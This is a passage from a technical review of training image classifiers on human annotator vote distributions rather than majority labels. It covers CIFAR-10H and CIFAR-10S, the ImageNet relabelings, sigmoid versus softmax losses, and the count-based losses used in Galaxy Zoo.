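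The loss from using majority labels therefore depends on how many items are close to an even split. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent $\beta$, where the probability that an item lies within $\epsilon$ of an even split shrinks like $\epsilon^\beta$. With majority labels from $m$ annotators per item, the variance is proportional to $m^{-(1-\beta/2)}$ for large $m$. Going from 5 annotators to 50 cuts the variance to 10% if the votes are kept separate. With majority labels, it falls to 18% if $\beta$ is 0.5 and to 32% if $\beta$ is 1, and it does not fall if $\beta$ is 2. Above 2, more annotators make the estimate worse, because the majority labels become almost perfectly separable and the fitted weights grow unstable.

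The advantage of separate votes depends on assuming the right response curve. With the wrong curve, their variance has the form $a + b/m$, where $a$ comes from the mismatch between the assumed and real curves. More votes shrink only $b/m$, and majority labels are then safer. But Cheng and colleagues prove that if each annotator's reliability can be estimated well from the votes, a classifier can use that estimate to keep the votes separate and recover the $1/m$ rate.

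They also prove that majority labels alone aren't enough to determine how confident a classifier should be. Different combinations of annotator count and response curve can produce the same majority labels, so calibrating a classifier requires knowing both from another source. Dataset makers lose nothing by publishing the raw votes, since anyone who prefers majority labels can compute them.

The October 2026 version of the paper tests the theory on three datasets. One of them, BlueBirds, has 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 labels per photograph. Cheng and colleagues fitted classifiers to features from a pretrained network using 1 to 35 labels per photograph. More labels reduced classification error with both methods, but separate labels gave lower error and better calibration.

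On CIFAR-10H, separate votes clearly helped only on the contested pictures, although the theory predicts a wider gap on easier problems. Cheng and colleagues point out that labelers agree unanimously on more than 80% of the pictures once the task is a yes-or-no question about one class, so the two methods train on the same labels for those pictures. This explains the result well, but it also means that the formulas for large $m$ poorly predict how much separate votes will help on easy pictures.

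The third test used CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial annotators, whose labels were drawn from a network's output probabilities. Training on separate labels beat training on majority labels. It also beat two methods that estimate annotators' reliability, Dawid and Skene's and a later one called GLAD. Both methods did better when the classifier trained on their estimated probabilities rather than their single best labels. However, the test favours separate labels because the artificial annotators follow exactly the kind of model that the classifier fits.

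### Asking each person for more

A forced choice doesn't record an annotator's doubts, so Collins and colleagues asked fewer people for more detailed answers. They recruited 248 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for online studies, and paid them $8 an hour, with a possible bonus of up to another dollar. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S, has 6,200 answers for 1,000 pictures, or about six per picture. They chose the 886 pictures that annotators had disagreed about most in CIFAR-10H and added 114 clear ones, mixed in so that nearly every annotator saw some.

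Each person gave the most probable class with a probability from 0 to 100, and could add a second class with its own probability. They also ticked every class the picture definitely did not show. They were asked to consider how 100 crowd workers would respond, so their answers are partly forecasts of a vote. This may help the answers match the CIFAR-10H votes used in testing.

These answers usually leave some probability unassigned. Suppose someone gives truck 70% and automobile 20%, and rules out every other class except ship and airplane. The remaining 10% can be spread evenly over the eight other classes, at 1.25% each, or split between just ship and airplane, at 5% each. The researchers call the second method "clamp". If someone assigns the full 100% to two classes without ruling out all the rest, clamp still reserves a tenth for the classes left open, a share the researchers chose by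 testing several values on held-out data.

The answers were fairly stable. Each person saw two pictures twice, and about 7% changed their first choice the second time. The others changed the probability they gave that choice by six points on average. Across pictures, the entropy of the new labels had a correlation of 0.596 with the entropy of the CIFAR-10H votes.

Training on labels from six of these annotators worked about as well as training on votes from 51 ordinary voters. With averaged labels, the cross-entropy to held-out CIFAR-10H votes was 1.37 for the new labels and 1.33 for the votes. When the researchers instead drew one annotator's label for each batch, these scores improved to 1.28 and 1.29. Both differences are well within the 95% intervals. The test is also limited because only 900 of the 7,000 training labels changed.

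The advantage is clearer with very few annotators. With one annotator per image, networks trained on the new labels had a loss of 12.6 after a one-step adversarial attack, compared with 19.2 for networks trained on ordinary votes. A single ordinary vote is a hard label, so this mostly shows that training on one person's stated doubts makes a network less overconfident.

Collecting fuller answers from six annotators can take longer than collecting votes from 51. A fuller answer took a median of 32 seconds and a vote took 1.8, so six fuller answers take 192 seconds per picture and 51 votes take about 92. Collins and colleagues also tested ignoring parts of the fuller answers. They estimated the time saved by dividing the 32 seconds equally among five inputs, which is a rough assumption. All the results below come from drawing one annotator's label per batch.

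| What each annotator provides | Seconds per picture | Cross-entropy to human votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote (51 annotators) | 92 | 1.293 ± 0.08 |
| Two likeliest classes, no probabilities | 77 | 1.300 ± 0.06 |
| Likeliest class with probability | 77 | 1.320 ± 0.08 |
| The same, plus impossible classes | 115 | 1.299 ± 0.06 |
| Two likeliest classes with probabilities | 154 | 1.287 ± 0.10 |
| The same, plus impossible classes | 192 | 1.281 ± 0.06 |

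None of these differences is larger than the uncertainty. Naming only the two most likely classes and splitting the probability equally between them gives nearly the same result as the full answer in well under half the time. Collins and colleagues conclude that the stated probabilities do help, and the gap is somewhat larger on their own held-out labels (2.36 compared with 2.45), but the intervals overlap there too. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) analyzes theoretically which extra information, such as a confidence score or probabilities for the other classes, is most useful alongside one hard label.

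Response times also leave out much of the cost of a vote. CIFAR-10H workers spent about 15 minutes, including practice and attention checks, to produce 200 usable votes, or 4.5 seconds per vote. At $8 an hour, 51 votes would cost 51 cents. For CIFAR-10S, 27 answers per person at 32 seconds each come to about 48 cents per picture, before the time for instructions. By this estimate the two methods cost about the same, and the fuller answers in CIFAR-10S make most sense when annotators are hard to find, such as medical specialists.

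### How much of the distribution to ask for

Sucholutsky and colleagues compared label types by counting the comparisons each one determines, such as whether a picture is closer to the average dog than to the average deer. For $n$ pictures and $k$ classes, hard labels determine $n(k-1) + n^2(1-1/k)$ comparisons and soft labels determine $kn(k+n-2)/2$. With 10,000 pictures and ten classes, that is about 90 million for hard labels and 500 million for soft ones. The researchers assume a soft label costs $k$ times as much as a hard one, so in this example soft labels determine 5.6 times as many comparisons at ten times the cost.

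In the simulations, soft labels were at least about as good value as hard labels when there were few pictures or few classes. Hard labels were better value when there were many pictures and many classes and cost mattered a lot. *Sparse* labels, which give probabilities for only a few classes per picture, were often better value than either. The exact trade-off depends on the assumed prices, which don't fit the real datasets well. With ten classes, a soft label is assumed to cost as much as ten hard ones, but a CIFAR-10H label takes 51 votes, and a single CIFAR-10S answer takes as long as 18 votes.

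Their experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures supports sparse labels more directly. Workers set ten sliders per picture to show how well each class described it. The researchers kept only the highest two, three or four values, added these labels to the 1,000 from CIFAR-10S, and trained networks on the combined set. The table gives cross-entropy on four sets of test images, ordered from most to least familiar.

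| Classes kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 v6 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Keeping two classes in each label is enough for familiar images, and keeping four helps a little on unfamiliar ones. Labels with all ten classes take the most work to collect and gave the worst results on every test set. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe these full slider labels as the noisiest of their human labels, and the last few sliders evidently added more noise than information.

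### More labels or more images

For accuracy, labeling more images is usually better than collecting more labels per image. Schmarje and colleagues trained a fixed network on labels from 20 methods across their ten datasets. Median accuracy rose from about 55% to 69% as the budget grew from one label on a tenth of the images to one on every image. Another tenfold increase, to ten labels per image, raised it only to about 72%.

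They also compared ways to spend a fixed budget averaging one label per image, with a network filling in the missing labels. Accuracy was highest when every image had one label. Covering more images also worked better for matching human disagreement when the labels were hard. For soft labels, the researchers report lower KL divergences, which would mean a closer match, with five votes on a fifth of the images or ten on a tenth. They tuned the final network's settings for ten votes per image, which may have favoured collecting more votes on fewer images.

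Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that labeling more pictures once improves accuracy more than collecting many votes per picture. The 2019 networks trained from scratch on 9,000 pictures reached about 84% accuracy, and human votes added one point. Ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 hard labels reach about 95%. At 0.75 cents each, single labels for the other 40,000 pictures would cost about $300, compared with $3,900 for CIFAR-10H. This comparison assumes that extra pictures are free, which is often untrue in medicine or field biology.

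For object detection, where annotators draw boxes around objects, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) compared ways to split a limited labeling budget on document pages and chest X-rays. It concluded that repeated labels don't always bring a significant advantage but could help when the budget is tight.

No published comparison settles whether it is better to label more images or collect more votes per image when training on human label distributions. Kohli kept the set of items fixed and named the split between items and annotators as an open problem. The 511,400 judgments in CIFAR-10H would have been enough for ten votes on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Results on text suggest that ten votes would preserve most of the benefit for matching distributions, and the network would have five times as many images to learn from as CIFAR-10H contains.

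### Concentrating votes on contested images

Extra votes are wasted on a picture that everyone recognises, so a project could collect one label for each clear picture and many for each contested one. Sucholutsky and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10S labels for its 1,000 mostly ambiguous pictures and hard labels for the other 9,000. With 80 training pictures per class, the cross-entropy was 1.68, compared with 1.67 for votes on every picture and 1.80 for hard labels alone. Soft labels on a tenth of the dataset therefore brought nearly all the improvement. The networks were weak because they were trained on only 800 pictures, so the same test on full-sized training sets would be more convincing.

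The researchers knew which pictures were contested because CIFAR-10H already had votes on them. Anyone building a new dataset would need another way to find contested pictures. One option is to collect five votes on every picture and 45 more wherever the first five disagree. If people choose the same class 95% of the time on average, five votes will be unanimous on at least 77% of pictures ($0.95^5$), and on more if disagreement is concentrated in certain pictures. This would require an average of at most about 15 votes per picture, cutting the cost for CIFAR-10's training images from $19,000 to about $5,700.

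This method would find strongly contested pictures but miss many milder cases. Five people would all agree on the deer picture only 13% of the time, but they would all agree 59% of the time on a picture with 90% agreement, which would then keep a hard label. Choosing pictures by a network's uncertainty instead of a first round of votes would save more money, as Collins and colleagues suggest in calling for active methods of choosing pictures. The network would have to be uncertain about the pictures people find hard, though, and in the experiment by Singh and colleagues the uncertainty of networks trained on majority labels correlated with human disagreement at only 0.35.

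## ImageNet test sets labelled again by people

When people disagree about a CIFAR-10 picture, it is usually because they can't see it well enough. ImageNet's photographs are much sharper, and their single labels often fail because several labels are true of the picture or because two classes mean the same thing. In these cases, collecting more votes for a single class would not settle which label is right, since more than one label is correct.

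Since 2020, several groups have had people relabel ImageNet pictures. Most worked on the validation set of 50,000 pictures, which researchers use for testing because the official test labels are not public. They mainly collected lists of valid labels, which require a different loss than a distribution of votes does.

### How the original labels came about

ImageNet's makers found pictures for each class by searching the web for its name, such as "whippet". They showed the results in a grid to workers on Mechanical Turk, who ticked every picture that contained a whippet. The instructions told workers to ignore other objects. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the workers also didn't know what the other 999 classes were. Workers could reject the search term as a label but couldn't suggest a better one.

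Tsipras and colleagues repeated this task with about 14 plausible labels per picture. For nearly 40% of pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original one. Pictures with several objects explain only part of this, because workers also accepted many labels for pictures in which they saw a single object. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the candidates side by side.

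Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, show a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a desk and a printer. They also found overlapping classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", which people now use interchangeably. OpenCLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, put 36% of the "laptop" training pictures in the laptop class and 45% in the notebook class. The "tiger cat" class includes striped house cats, South American wildcats and tigers.

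If fifty people had to choose one label for a photo of a laptop, their votes might split evenly between "laptop" and "notebook". The entropy of their votes would be as high as for a badly blurred picture, even though everyone recognised the object.

### Asking which labels are valid

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set and called the result ReaL, for "Reassessed Labels". Predictions from 19 models gave about 13 candidate labels per picture, which was still too many. Five experts therefore labelled 256 pictures, and the researchers used these to find six models whose predictions included 97.1% of the labels the experts accepted, with 7.4 candidates per picture. Only 28.3% of those candidates were right, so people still had to sort them.

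When all the models agreed with an image's original label, the researchers kept it without human review. Five raters judged each of the remaining 24,889 images, with up to eight candidate labels shown at once. For each candidate, they answered "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise.

Beyer and colleagues combined the answers by fitting Dawid and Skene's model of rater errors. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth rater, since non-experts often can't tell similar species apart. They chose a cut-off and kept every label above it, which gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. They discarded the other 3,163 pictures, which had no label above the cut-off.

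The cut-off removes the disagreement that CIFAR-10H preserves, but the researchers also published the individual answers.

ReaL counts a prediction as correct if it is in the picture's set of labels. The original labels score 90.0%. Two models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored about 90.5%, so they matched people's judgments slightly better than the original labels did. BiT-L had an advantage because it was one of the six models that proposed candidate labels, but Noisy Student was not one of those six.

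Strong models also learn which of several valid labels ImageNet happens to use. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose among the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time.

### Asking for the main object

Tsipras and colleagues used 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class. They cut the roughly 14 candidate labels per picture to a handful, keeping mainly those that workers had often accepted in the yes-or-no task. For the 6,761 pictures that still had a plausible alternative to the original label, nine annotators saw all the remaining candidates together. The annotators ticked one label for each distinct object and identified the main object. They had to guess if they were unsure what an object was. The two tasks cost about $12,000, three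 times the wages for CIFAR-10H's 10,000 pictures.

In 650 of the 2,156 pictures with objects from several classes, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the original label. For example, the original label might be "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, when people mainly see a military uniform. Models still often predicted the original label on such pictures, probably because they had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, such as the use of "pickelhaube" for pictures of uniforms with spiked helmets.

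The main-object answers are the closest equivalent to CIFAR-10H votes across all 1,000 classes, because each annotator had to choose exactly one label. But if five people choose the dog and four choose the ball, the split shows disagreement about which object is the main one, not doubt about what either object is.

### The 2026 relabelings

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague had a small team of trained annotators relabel 31,250 pictures from 625 classes of the validation set. They left out most wild animals that only experts can identify. They found several valid labels for 37.9% of the pictures and none for 4.3%.

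Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, extended the work to all 50,000 pictures and named the result ReImageNet. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any ImageNet class. Seven annotators worked through groups of related classes, discussed difficult cases and revised the class definitions as they went. They first tried to label every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they switched to labelling objects that stand out at first sight.

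The number of pictures with several labels depends heavily on the labelling procedure. The last row of the table below shows ImageNetV2, a test set of 10,000 new pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected them by repeating ImageNet's original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Anzaku, Hong and colleagues later relabelled the set, offering annotators 20 candidate labels per picture (*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, 2024).

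| Relabelling | Pictures | Several labels | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 50,000 | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues' set | 10,000 | 21.6% | not given |
| 625-class set | 31,250 | 37.9% | 4.3% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 33.3% | 3.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 47.9% | 1.3% |

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compares ReaL with the ImageNetV2 relabelling and concludes that ImageNetV2 has a far higher proportion of pictures with several labels. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the two labelling procedures. Shankar and colleagues had earlier sampled pictures from both test sets and found much closer rates, 30.0% and 34.4%.

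The relabelings also differ on individual pictures. In their 2024 review, Kisel and colleagues found that more than one study had checked 57.2% of the validation set, but their labels matched for only 33% of it.

#### Scores and rankings

The new labels raise some models' scores much more than others'. These accuracies cover the 48,114 ReImageNet pictures with at least one valid label. The ranks are among the ten models listed, and the kinds follow the paper's grouping.

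| Model | Kind | Original labels | ReImageNet | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1 → 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% | 2 → 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3 → 5 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | Image and text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4 → 3 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5 → 7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Image and text | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6 → 4 |
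| SigLIP | Image and text | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8 → 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 9 → 9 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% | 10 → 10 |

The models' ranking changes only in the middle, where models that learned from pictures and text overtake two that relied on ImageNet's labels. The gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 shrinks from about 19 points to 14. On the 2,763 pictures whose single new label contradicts the original one, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. This fits the idea that supervised models have learned some of ImageNet's mistakes.

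Some of the increase comes from more lenient scoring, because a model can now name any of several objects. The annotators may also have favoured the language models. In a second pass, which was still under way, they could see the models' predictions, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may influence people. That influence can't be the whole explanation, because language models gained 6 to 11 points on the 625-class set before annotators saw any of their answers. But those gains are also inflated, because Kisel and colleagues counted every prediction as correct on pictures with no valid label, which gives each model 4.3 points on the new labels regardless of what it predicts.

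### Both true, or one of the two

If a picture shows a dog chasing a ball, the labels "dog" and "ball" are both correct. But if a picture shows a single grey animal that half of the annotators call a dog and the other half call a wolf, only one of those labels is correct.

A softmax target gives the two labels 0.5 each in both cases. The alternative is to treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A *sigmoid* function turns each logit $o_c$ into its own probability $s_c$, and the loss adds up the cross-entropies of all the questions:

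$$s_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-o_c}} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_c \bigl[\,t_c \log s_c + (1-t_c)\log(1-s_c)\,\bigr]$$

The target $t_c$ is 1 for every valid label and 0 for the rest, so for the dog with the ball it is (1, 1, 0) in the order dog, ball, wolf. Here are two possible sets of logits for that picture:

| Logits | Softmax | Sigmoids | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, −4 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.05 |
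| −4, −4, −12 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.00 | 8.04 |

The softmax gives the same output for both rows because it depends only on differences between logits. With sigmoids, the first row means that the dog and the ball are both there, and the second means that neither is. A softmax can't represent either case. The softmax loss on this picture also can't fall below log 2, or 0.69, while the sigmoid loss can approach zero.

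Sigmoids work less well for the grey animal that could be a dog or a wolf. Targets of 0.5 for each class bring both logits to zero, which is reasonable for each class alone. But if the two answers were independent, there would be a 25% chance that the animal is both and a 25% chance that it is neither. Softmax rules out both outcomes because it treats the classes as mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so it is the natural choice for CIFAR-10H. ImageNet has some images with an ambiguous object and others with several objects, and a picture of the grey animal chasing a ball would have both features.

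Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) note in *Re-labeling ImageNet* that if half the training pictures of dogs with balls are labelled only "dog" and the other half only "ball", a softmax network does best by predicting 0.5 for each. The same is true of a network with sigmoids, so changing the loss isn't enough to teach a network that both objects are present. It needs training labels that include both.

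### Training without new human labels

None of the main relabelings covers the 1.28 million training images. Beyer and colleagues therefore tried two changes to training that don't need new human labels. The first replaced the softmax with sigmoids but still treated the original label as the only correct one. The second removed images with doubtful labels. They divided the training set into ten parts and, for each part, trained BiT-L on the other nine and compared its predictions on that part with the original labels. They then removed the roughly 10% of images where the prediction and label differed.

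The table gives ReaL accuracy for a ResNet-50, as the median of three runs.

| Training | 90 epochs | 270 epochs | 900 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, all pictures | 82.5% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Sigmoids, all pictures | 83.0% | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| Softmax, cleaned set | 82.8% | 83.7% | 83.3% |
| Sigmoids, cleaned set | 83.1% | 84.3% | 84.1% |

Sigmoids and cleaning together add 2.5 points at 900 epochs. Part of that gap arises because ordinary training had got worse by then, probably by memorising bad labels. When each method is trained for its best number of epochs, the gain is 1.4 points, about the same as human votes add on CIFAR-10H. It isn't obvious why sigmoids help when the labels stay the same. The effect of cleaning is easier to understand, but BiT-L had learned from pictures outside ImageNet, and the choice of what to delete may have passed on some of that extra knowledge.

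Classifiers are normally trained on random crops of images, and about 8% of crops contain no part of the labelled object. Yun and colleagues replaced the training labels with machine-generated ones. They ran a strong classifier, EfficientNet-L2, on every training image and stored its scores for each cell of a 15×15 grid. For each crop, they averaged the scores in that region and applied a softmax to get a soft label. A crop showing only a ball is then labelled "ball", even if the image's original label is "dog".

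Training with soft machine labels for each crop raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the original validation labels from 77.5% to 78.9%. One soft label for the whole picture gave 78.5%, and a hard label for each crop gave 78.4%. Replacing each picture's original label with one hard label, a better classifier's top choice, gave no gain. Soft labels from a weaker classifier, EfficientNet-B1, lowered accuracy to 76.1%.

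Yun and colleagues call their targets multi-labels, but they trained with a softmax. The target for a crop showing both a dog and a ball splits the probability between them, as if only one label could be correct. The method is therefore closer to distillation than to training on sets of valid labels, and it does not use disagreement between people.

### Human votes on ImageNet pictures

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues showed each candidate picture from Flickr to at least ten Mechanical Turk workers, in the same kind of grid as the original ImageNet labelling task. A picture's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who ticked it for its class. The original validation pictures average 0.71.

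A selection frequency of 0.71 for "dog" means that 71% of workers ticked the picture as a dog. Nobody asked the other 29% what they saw instead, so the remaining 0.29 can't be divided among other classes to make a soft label. The frequency could serve as a sigmoid target for "dog", but the targets for the other 999 classes would be unknown. Tsipras and colleagues measured selection frequencies for all their candidate labels, so their data would provide more of these targets.

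Ten votes per picture also give only a rough measure of selection frequency, which affected ImageNetV2. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original validation set, although Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to errors in the measured frequencies. A picture that half of all workers would accept still gets seven or more votes out of ten about 17% of the time, so if a pool contains many such pictures, choosing by measured frequency admits too many hard ones. According to Anzaku and colleagues, correcting for this bias reduces the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

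ImageNet-16H is more like CIFAR-10H because people had to choose one class. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) distorted 1,200 ImageNet pictures from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and oven, with four levels of noise each. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, about six for each of the 4,800 distorted pictures. Each answer has a confidence rating of low, medium or high, which CIFAR-10H lacks. People disagree mostly because the noise makes the pictures hard to see, as the small size does in CIFAR-10. Little of the disagreement comes from pictures that show several objects, a typical problem in ImageNet.

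Steyvers and colleagues combined human and machine answers, and did not use the votes as training targets. At the highest noise level, combining one person's choice with one network's choice was right 63.6% of the time, and adding the person's confidence rating raised this to 68.6%. Combining people with networks works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The estimated correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people. If training on human votes makes a network's uncertainty more like people's, it could also make the network less useful to combine with people, though Steyvers and colleagues did not test this. Recent work still uses the dataset to study people and models together, including *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), which studies when to disclose information to people.

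Nobody appears to have trained a network on human label distributions at ImageNet's scale. Fifty votes on each training picture would take 64 million judgments, even if people could choose among 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10H remains the usual testbed, as in the 2026 experiments by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh. Researchers could already run a smaller experiment with the individual answers that Beyer and colleagues published for 24,889 validation pictures. They could give a label that three of five raters accepted a sigmoid target of 0.6, fine-tune a pretrained network on some of these pictures, and test it on the rest.

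## Results on other kinds of images

About 95% of the votes in CIFAR-10H go to the original label, which leaves soft labels little room to improve accuracy. People disagree far more about facial expressions or the shapes of faint galaxies, often for reasons other than image size. In some of these cases, further evidence could show who was right.

### Faces

*Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes FER+, a dataset of about 35,000 faces, each labelled by ten crowd workers with one of eight emotions. The faces came from a web search for emotion words. Workers had to pick a single emotion even if a face showed two, such as happiness and surprise.

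A few workers per face were not enough to find the majority label. On a sample of 10,000 faces, the most common answer among three workers matched the most common answer among all ten only 46% of the time. The figure was about 67% with five workers and above 80% with seven.

Barsoum and colleagues trained a VGG network from scratch five times on each of four kinds of target and scored its predictions against the majority emotion. The ± values are standard deviations over the five runs.

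| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority label | 83.9% ± 0.6 |
| Any emotion with over 30% of the votes | 84.0% ± 0.4 |
| Human label distribution | 84.7% ± 0.2 |
| Label sampling | 85.0% ± 0.4 |

In the second row, the network trained on whichever permitted emotion already had the highest predicted probability. This brought almost no improvement, although it should suit faces with mixed emotions.

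Barsoum and colleagues write that label sampling and soft labels both beat majority labels by over one point, with a t-value of about 3.1. Those figures are correct for label sampling, but soft labels lead by 0.9 points, with a t-value of about 2.6 across the five runs, which is borderline (p ≈ 0.05). Both gains are about as large as on CIFAR-10H, although people disagree much more about faces.

The experiment doesn't show whether the networks learned which faces people disagree about, because it measured only accuracy. It also didn't include label smoothing as a control. Barsoum and colleagues suggest that label sampling may have done slightly better because it resembles DisturbLabel, a method that randomly replaces some training labels and needs no human votes.

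### Galaxies and a loss that counts votes

In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers answer questions about pictures of galaxies. The first question is whether the galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disk. Only volunteers who see features, and don't think they are looking at a disk from the side, are asked whether the galaxy has a bar, a straight band of stars across the centre. A galaxy may therefore have 40 answers to the first question and 10 to the question about bars.

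Dividing the votes by their total hides this difference. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo: Probabilistic Morphology through Bayesian CNNs and Active Learning*, kept the counts instead. They assumed that a fixed share of all possible volunteers would answer "bar" for a given picture, and that the $N$ people who answered were a random sample of them. If the network predicts a share $f$, the probability that $k$ of the $N$ say "bar" is binomial:

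$$P(k\,|\,N,f) = \binom{N}{k} f^{k}(1-f)^{N-k}$$

Training maximises this probability, or equivalently minimises its negative logarithm. The binomial coefficient doesn't depend on the network, so it drops out and leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = -k\log f - (N-k)\log(1-f) = N \cdot H(p,q)$$

where $H(p,q)$ is the cross-entropy between the vote shares $(k/N,\ 1-k/N)$ and the prediction $(f,\ 1-f)$. The count-based loss is therefore the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of votes.

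Plain cross-entropy treats 3 votes out of 5 and 30 out of 50 identically, and both have their lowest loss at a prediction of 60%. If the network predicts 90%, its cross-entropy is 0.31 nats above the minimum in both cases, but its binomial loss is 1.56 above the minimum for the five votes and 15.6 for the fifty. The binomial loss differs because 3 out of 5 is about 5 times as probable if the true share is 60% as if it is 90%, while 30 out of 50 is nearly 6 million times as probable. The gradient of the binomial loss on the logit is $Nf - k$, which is 1.5 for the five votes and 15 for the fifty, so the picture with more votes has ten times the effect on the weights.

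On CIFAR-10H this would change almost nothing, because every picture has about 51 votes.

#### Letting the network be unsure about the share

The binomial loss can penalize errors too heavily. If a network predicts that 0.1% of people will choose an answer and 2 out of 40 do, those two votes add 13.8 nats to the loss. In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues (2021) report that the method failed for vote shares near 0 or 1, and for questions that didn't suit the galaxy.

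They therefore made the network predict a range of plausible shares. For a question with two answers, it outputs two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a *beta distribution* over the unknown share $\rho$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the binomial probability averaged over that distribution:

$$P(k\,|\,N,\alpha,\beta) = \int_0^1 \text{Bin}(k\,|\,\rho,N)\,\text{Beta}(\rho\,|\,\alpha,\beta)\,d\rho = \binom{N}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;N-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

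Here $B$ is the beta function, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The integral in the 2021 paper is over $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but it should be over $\rho$.) The mean prediction is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ means less uncertainty in that prediction. For more than two answers, the same construction is called a Dirichlet-multinomial.

The table compares the loss, in nats, for a prediction of 90% with the loss for one of 60%. The last column uses $(\alpha,\beta) = (9,1)$ and $(6,4)$, which are fairly tentative versions of the two predictions.

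| Votes | Cross-entropy on shares | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| 30 of 50 | 0.31 | 15.56 | 2.46 |

Fifty votes still affect the loss more than five, but a network that assigns high uncertainty to its prediction no longer incurs a very large loss when that prediction is wrong.

#### Results on galaxies

The 2021 network trained on 249,581 galaxies with at least three votes each. Most had about five, and roughly 59,000 had at least 30. On test galaxies with at least 34 votes, its accuracy at predicting the most popular answer ranged from 77% for the number of spiral arms to 99% for whether the galaxy is a disk seen from the side.

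An uploading mistake allowed a more informative test. Volunteers were shown 387 galaxies two or more times, so each of these galaxies had more than 75 votes, enough to measure the true vote shares quite precisely. The network's predictions were about as close to those shares as the votes of ten volunteers would be.

These results show that training on counts works well, but they don't show how much better it works than training on majority labels. Walmsley and colleagues only roughly compared their 2019 networks with two earlier networks that other researchers had trained on majority answers. The 2019 networks probably beat one and matched the other, but the samples and training data differed.

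Accounting for the number of votes didn't eliminate overconfidence either. For the smooth-or-featured question, the 2019 network overestimated by about 50% how often its predictions would fall within two percentage points of the observed share. Averaging 30 predictions, each made with a random part of the network switched off, reduced this overestimate to 17%. For bars, averaging reduced it from 92% to 46%.

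Unequal vote counts have since become normal in Galaxy Zoo. In *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (2025), about 78% of the pictures left the queue with fewer than 40 votes, most of them with fewer than ten, because the network's predictions for them were already confident. Under a binomial loss, the pictures with less confident predictions would weigh several times as much as the rest, only because more people voted on them.

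Galaxy Zoo also shows that training on votes is possible at a very large scale. According to *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): From images to multiwavelength catalogues* (2025), researchers trained the project's current network, Zoobot, on 820,000 images with over 100 million volunteer votes, then fine-tuned it on another 1.56 million labels for Euclid space telescope images. Collecting fifty votes for every ImageNet training image would take fewer than 100 million votes. Galaxy votes are easier to collect at this scale, though, because each question has only a few possible answers and the volunteers are unpaid.

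### Plankton, trees and other contested pictures

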